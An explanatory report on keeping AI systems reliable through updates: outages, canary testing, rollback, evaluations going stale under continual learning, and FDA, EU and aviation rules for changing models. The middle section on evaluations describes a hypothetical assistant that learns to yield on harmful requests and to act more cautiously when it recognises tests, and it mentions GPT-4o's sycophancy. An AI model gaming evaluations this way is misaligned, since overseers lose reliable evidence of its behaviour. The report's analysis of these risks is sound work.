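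On December 5, another change that reached the whole network almost at once disrupted about 28% of the applications behind it for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most changes to settings now spread in stages, with automatic rollback. If the bot model receives a file it cannot read, the software keeps using the last good one, or lets traffic through without the bot check if there is none. Cloudflare also found that its staff needed its own network to reach the tools for repairing it, so it created backup access to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people.

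A day-long canary is too slow for a file that goes out of date within minutes. But a file that crashes the software does so almost immediately, so releasing this one to a few machines for even a minute or two first could have exposed the fault. In an emergency, a team can shorten the stages and still catch faults that show at once, but it could miss faults that take days to appear.

### Faults that leave no error message

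A chatbot's wrong answers are harder to detect than a server crash, because they usually look like any other answer, while a crash produces an error code that software can count. The Cloudflare outage caused both obvious and hidden faults. Customers on the newer version of Cloudflare's routing software got error messages. On the older version, traffic kept flowing, but every request received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors.

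Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows how long such faults can last. On August 5, 2025, the company began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic had used canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks, but its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company deployed the main fix on September 4, a month after the fault began.

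Todd Underwood, who leads reliability at Anthropic, argues in Google's *The One with AI and Todd Underwood* that the only sensible service-level objective for machine learning is the quality of the model's final output. If a payment system's model labels every transaction as fraud, it might as well be down, even though its servers are all running. A team therefore has to regularly grade a sample of real outputs. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

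Complaints can help here, as they did with the sepsis alerts in Michigan. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that uses a language model to group complaints from social media, forums and customer support. They say it has been the main source of warning for many outages. Expert testers can give earlier warnings. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking a release based on their judgments, even when A/B tests look good.

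Error budgets also need adapting because they count all failures equally. That suits downtime, where one minute is much like another, but a model's advice to take a fatal dose is much worse than a clumsy sentence. A company could set separate budgets for minor faults and let a single confirmed case of the worst kind stop a release.

### Failures that spread or combine

A canary comparison assumes that a fault in the new version stays in the canary group. Google notes that this can fail even for ordinary software, because the new version's response may change what a user sends next, and the old version may receive that request. Assigning whole users to one version prevents this, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

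1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of conversations per user and r is the correlation between them. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the 23,500 conversations in the earlier example become about 68,000.

Agents can also spread a fault through shared memory. The canary and control groups then get worse together, and comparing them shows little difference. The canary should therefore write to a separate memory, and the team should keep its data out of training until the canary passes. Google also recommends checking both groups against absolute limits, which would reveal a shared decline.

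Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened in the GPT-4o update. Ten changes can form 1,023 combinations, too many to test, so the team should test the exact combination it plans to release. If that fails, the team can remove the changes one at a time. Old repairs can complicate this by hiding deeper bugs. One of Anthropic's faults in 2025 came from such a bug, which surfaced when engineers removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed.

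Underwood suggests that if a model has worked for weeks without changes and suddenly fails along with five others, the fault is probably in the computer systems they share. A pandemic could produce the same pattern, because it changes the cases that all the models receive. Running the reference version on old test cases can distinguish the two causes, since only a fault in the shared systems should lower its score.

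### When the earlier version is not good enough

Rolling back an update helps only if the earlier version still works well. It cannot fix errors caused by changes in the world, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was itself somewhat sycophantic. Breck and colleagues suggest measuring in advance how quickly models go out of date by giving versions of different ages to small groups of users and plotting quality against age. If a three-month-old fraud model catches half as much fraud as a new one, the bank knows that it needs a more recent backup.

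The team can also restore some parts of a system and keep others. For example, it could return a hospital assistant to last month's weights but keep today's note about the ban on visits. Nobody has used this combination before, so the team should run it through the test suites first, ideally during a practice rollback. If no earlier version is good enough, the team needs an independent fallback while it prepares a repair.

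A faulty version may also influence later ones before anyone notices the fault. With a release every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for two days can affect nine or ten later updates, each of which may have trained on users' reactions to it. The team then has to return to a version from before the fault and exclude the data collected since, or the next update may learn the same behavior again. It should keep old versions for longer than a fault is likely to stay hidden. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the fault stayed hidden for about a month, so a team releasing every five hours would need to save more than 140 versions.

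## Keeping an approval valid when the system changes

Saved versions let a team undo an update, but an approval or outside safety test still covers only the version that was reviewed. If a model changes every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, the version tested in a two-week evaluation will be about 67 versions out of date by the end.

### How an evaluation goes out of date

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users while they work. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and has limited knowledge of how to exploit security flaws. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss such flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to comply when someone objects. It may also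 learn to recognize formal, systematic questions as tests and answer them more cautiously. The evaluators' findings no longer hold, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

Evaluating the model continuously would be expensive, and it could also make the evaluations less reliable. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model may adapt to tests that developers run repeatedly, especially if it learns from the test conversations. Developers can keep those conversations out of training only if they can tell them apart from real ones.

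The Oxford article predicted that continual learning at scale was some way off for the leading models. By March 2026, Composer was already training on its users' reactions, which is a milder form of continual learning. The article also treats stored memory as a smaller problem because people can delete a document, but stored lessons can make an agent's evaluation out of date even if nobody retrains the model.

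### Limits on drift and other proposals

The Oxford initiative makes four proposals and says that none is fully developed. Developers can already do part of each:

| Proposal | What is possible now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how far a model may drift from the evaluated version | Comparing both versions on fixed tests | A limit that also guarantees safe behavior outside the tests |
| Log what the model learns in use | Recording the training data, stored lessons and test scores | A reliable way to read what the weights have learned |
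| Separate stable safety behavior from the parts that learn | Putting a separate, frozen filter around the model | A reliable way to separate them within one set of weights |
| Certify the system continuously | Sharing monitoring results with a regulator | Agreed measures and lasting access for auditors |

A drift limit is more useful when it is based on the model's behavior than on the distance between two sets of weights. For example, a regulator could require a new evaluation if a model begins to comply with more than 1% of a fixed set of harmful requests. The distance between weights is easy to calculate, but a small change might weaken refusals while a large one leaves them intact.

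Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a model correctly refuses all 1,000 requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 similar requests a day would lead to 300 failures a day. The test also provides little evidence about requests unlike the ones it contains.

Chan suggests some checks that take fewer resources. One is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it is in use. It can work about as well as a language model that screens the text, with a fraction of the computing power. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs get consistent responses. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. This method needs no answer key, so it can still work when an event changes the right answers, but it will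 not catch a model that is consistently wrong. Chan cautions that these checks had not yet been tried on continually learning models and would probably not be enough.

Researchers could also look inside the model after each update to see whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still intact. This might reveal damage before the model's behavior changes. But current methods for finding these mechanisms assume a fixed model, so the Oxford initiative treats this as a research gap.

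### Change plans for US medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change normally requires a new application, but since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan.

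FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. **The changes.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, how often it expects to make it, and whether every hospital will get the same version. It also states whether people or software will carry out the updates.
2. **The protocol.** This fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests and the scores that a new version must reach. It also covers how the manufacturer will inform users and monitor the device.
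3. **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency will consider fully automatic updates, but it suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency first.

The FDA's examples show when a manufacturer with a plan for updates still needs a new approval. In one, a manufacturer plans to retrain an intensive care monitor so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The manufacturer can release the retrained model if it meets the agreed scores. If the model also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new approval to offer it for that use. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software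 as planned but has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in its protocol. It then needs a new approval, even though the plan included the retraining.

### A hypothetical plan for sepsis alerts

Suppose a manufacturer has approval for a model that warns staff of possible sepsis in adult hospital patients. The manufacturer's plan lets it change the alert threshold and retrain the model on data from newer patients, using the same inputs. Each new version is compared with the original, which is the reference version. The share of sepsis cases the new version catches can be at most 5 percentage points lower, both on a fixed set of earlier patients and on recent ones. It must also give fewer false alarms on the recent patients.

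| Change during a pandemic | Does the plan allow it? |
|---|---|
| Raising the alert threshold | Yes, if the new version passes the tests |
| Retraining with patients who have the new disease | Yes, if the new version passes the tests |
| Returning to an earlier approved version | Yes, if the plan includes rollback |
| Adding a test for the new disease as an input | No, because the plan does not list this input |
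| Adopting a new definition of sepsis | No, because the protocol uses the old one |
| Predicting who will need a ventilator | No, because this is a new use |

A hospital can still switch off the alerts whenever it wants.

The allowed changes may take too long. If the old and new versions are equally good but disagree on 10% of patients with sepsis, the number of sepsis patients needed to show that the loss is below 5 points is about

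n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 250

Here 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of passing. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the manufacturer needs data on about 12,000 patients. A hospital that admits 1,000 a month would take a year to supply that data, while 25 such hospitals could supply it in about two weeks, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses.

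The manufacturer could therefore also ask the FDA to approve a temporary measure. If the share of patients with alerts passed a set limit, the manufacturer could raise the alert threshold for 30 days while staff checked a sample of the patients who no longer triggered an alert. The manufacturer could write this rule without knowing which disease will cause the next pandemic, but the FDA would have to accept a change made before the usual evidence was available.

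*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turned rules of this kind into software and tried them on a sepsis model. After each retraining, the software tests the new version on the same 4,067 patients and approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm indicates whether the version already in use is at risk. When the researchers added a large batch of corrupted data, the new version caught only 42.8% of sepsis cases, below the minimum of 65%. The software rejected it and raised the alarm about the version in use. A hospital in that position has no model it can rely on and needs a fallback.

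The trial also shows why a team should try out its rules before submitting them. When one version caught 70.2% of cases, the software sent it to clinicians because it had fallen too far below the original's 72.3%. But the software approved the next version, which caught 69.7%. The thresholds were only illustrative. The software's drift score covers only changes in the inputs, so it would miss concept drift.

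### How often manufacturers use the plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers see a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. But the FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024, so many manufacturers of these devices applied before they knew what the agency wanted.

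Predetermined change control plans appear to be growing more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA this information privately, but a hospital choosing a device cannot see it.

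These figures count plans, not the updates made under them. One such update is the second version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for its manufacturer, describe how they tested it in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and the old one is used when those data are missing. The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

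Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version correctly identified 37 of the 83, and the original identified 34. The new version passed, although a difference of three patients could easily be due to chance. The records dated from 2005 to 2018, so the test could not measure how well the update works for today's patients.

Reports of harm after release do not fill this gap. A review of 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's database, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, found the reporting system inadequate for judging the devices' safety. A gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so the database has no category for it.

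### EU rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the act's requirements. A later change calls for a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

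Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how detailed the documentation must be. It is therefore unclear whether "retrain every three months on recent patients" would be enough, or whether the provider must also specify the data, tests and limits.

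Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A plausible example is a hospital model that retrains on data from patients its own alerts have helped. The article sets no numerical limit, so the provider must justify its safeguards, such as a comparison group without alerts.

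These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them from their general starting date of August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education | December 2, 2027 |
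| Systems in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Stand-alone systems already on the market before their compliance date are subject to the rules only if the provider substantially modifies them after that date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they are not modified. The exemption spares providers from redesigning old systems immediately, but it also gives them a reason not to improve outdated ones.

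Medical devices must also meet the EU's separate device law, under which an update may require another assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, say that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the device law, and the proposal was still under negotiation in August 2026. The AI Act now also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices, including Article 15, where device law protects people at least as well.

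A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so these articles probably would not have required a new assessment before an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Learning in flight

Aviation guidance is stricter. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that are trained beforehand and frozen when they are approved, but not models that learn in operation. A manufacturer that wants an aircraft system to learn in flight therefore has no agreed way under this guidance to show that the system is safe, although the exclusion is not a legal ban.

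EASA (2026) published a proposed new edition, open for comment until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and operations with no person present. Neither addition means that the system learns in flight, because a manufacturer can finish training on the ground and freeze the result.

Freezing the model keeps the fleet on one tested version. If 200 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there could soon be 200 versions, and testing one would provide little evidence about the others. The manufacturer can still collect data from every aircraft, train a new version on the ground and have it approved. A frozen model is easier to accept in aviation than in a hospital because the way a wing produces lift stays the same during an epidemic, while a hospital's patients can change within weeks.

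### Waiting for approval during a crisis

A strict approval process can stop a harmful update, but it also keeps an outdated model in use during the review. Suppose conditions change and a hospital network's model starts missing two more patients a day than a good model would. Over a 90-day review, that adds up to 180 extra missed patients. Releasing a good update immediately would avoid all of those misses, but if the update is bad, it would miss ten extra patients a day until staff notice and restore the old model.

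| Time taken to notice a bad update | Extra patients missed in 90 days if the update is bad | Waiting is better if the chance of a bad update is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 204 | 88% |
| 30 days | 420 | 43% |
| 90 days | 900 | 20% |

The calculation assumes that the review would catch every bad update. Quick detection and a rehearsed rollback make it safer to release an update before a full review. A regulator could therefore allow faster changes to systems whose faults show within days, and require more evidence for those whose outcomes take months to appear. In a pandemic, bad updates may be more likely and may take longer to notice, because the team is working in a hurry with few confirmed outcomes.

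Freyer and colleagues object that change plans cover only what a manufacturer can anticipate, which rules out open-ended learning. That is a serious limit for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, but it matters less for a risk score, because the manufacturer can anticipate the kind of correction a crisis will require without knowing what will cause the crisis. For example, the plan can specify how to rescale the probabilities if an illness becomes more or less common, what evidence to collect and when the correction expires.
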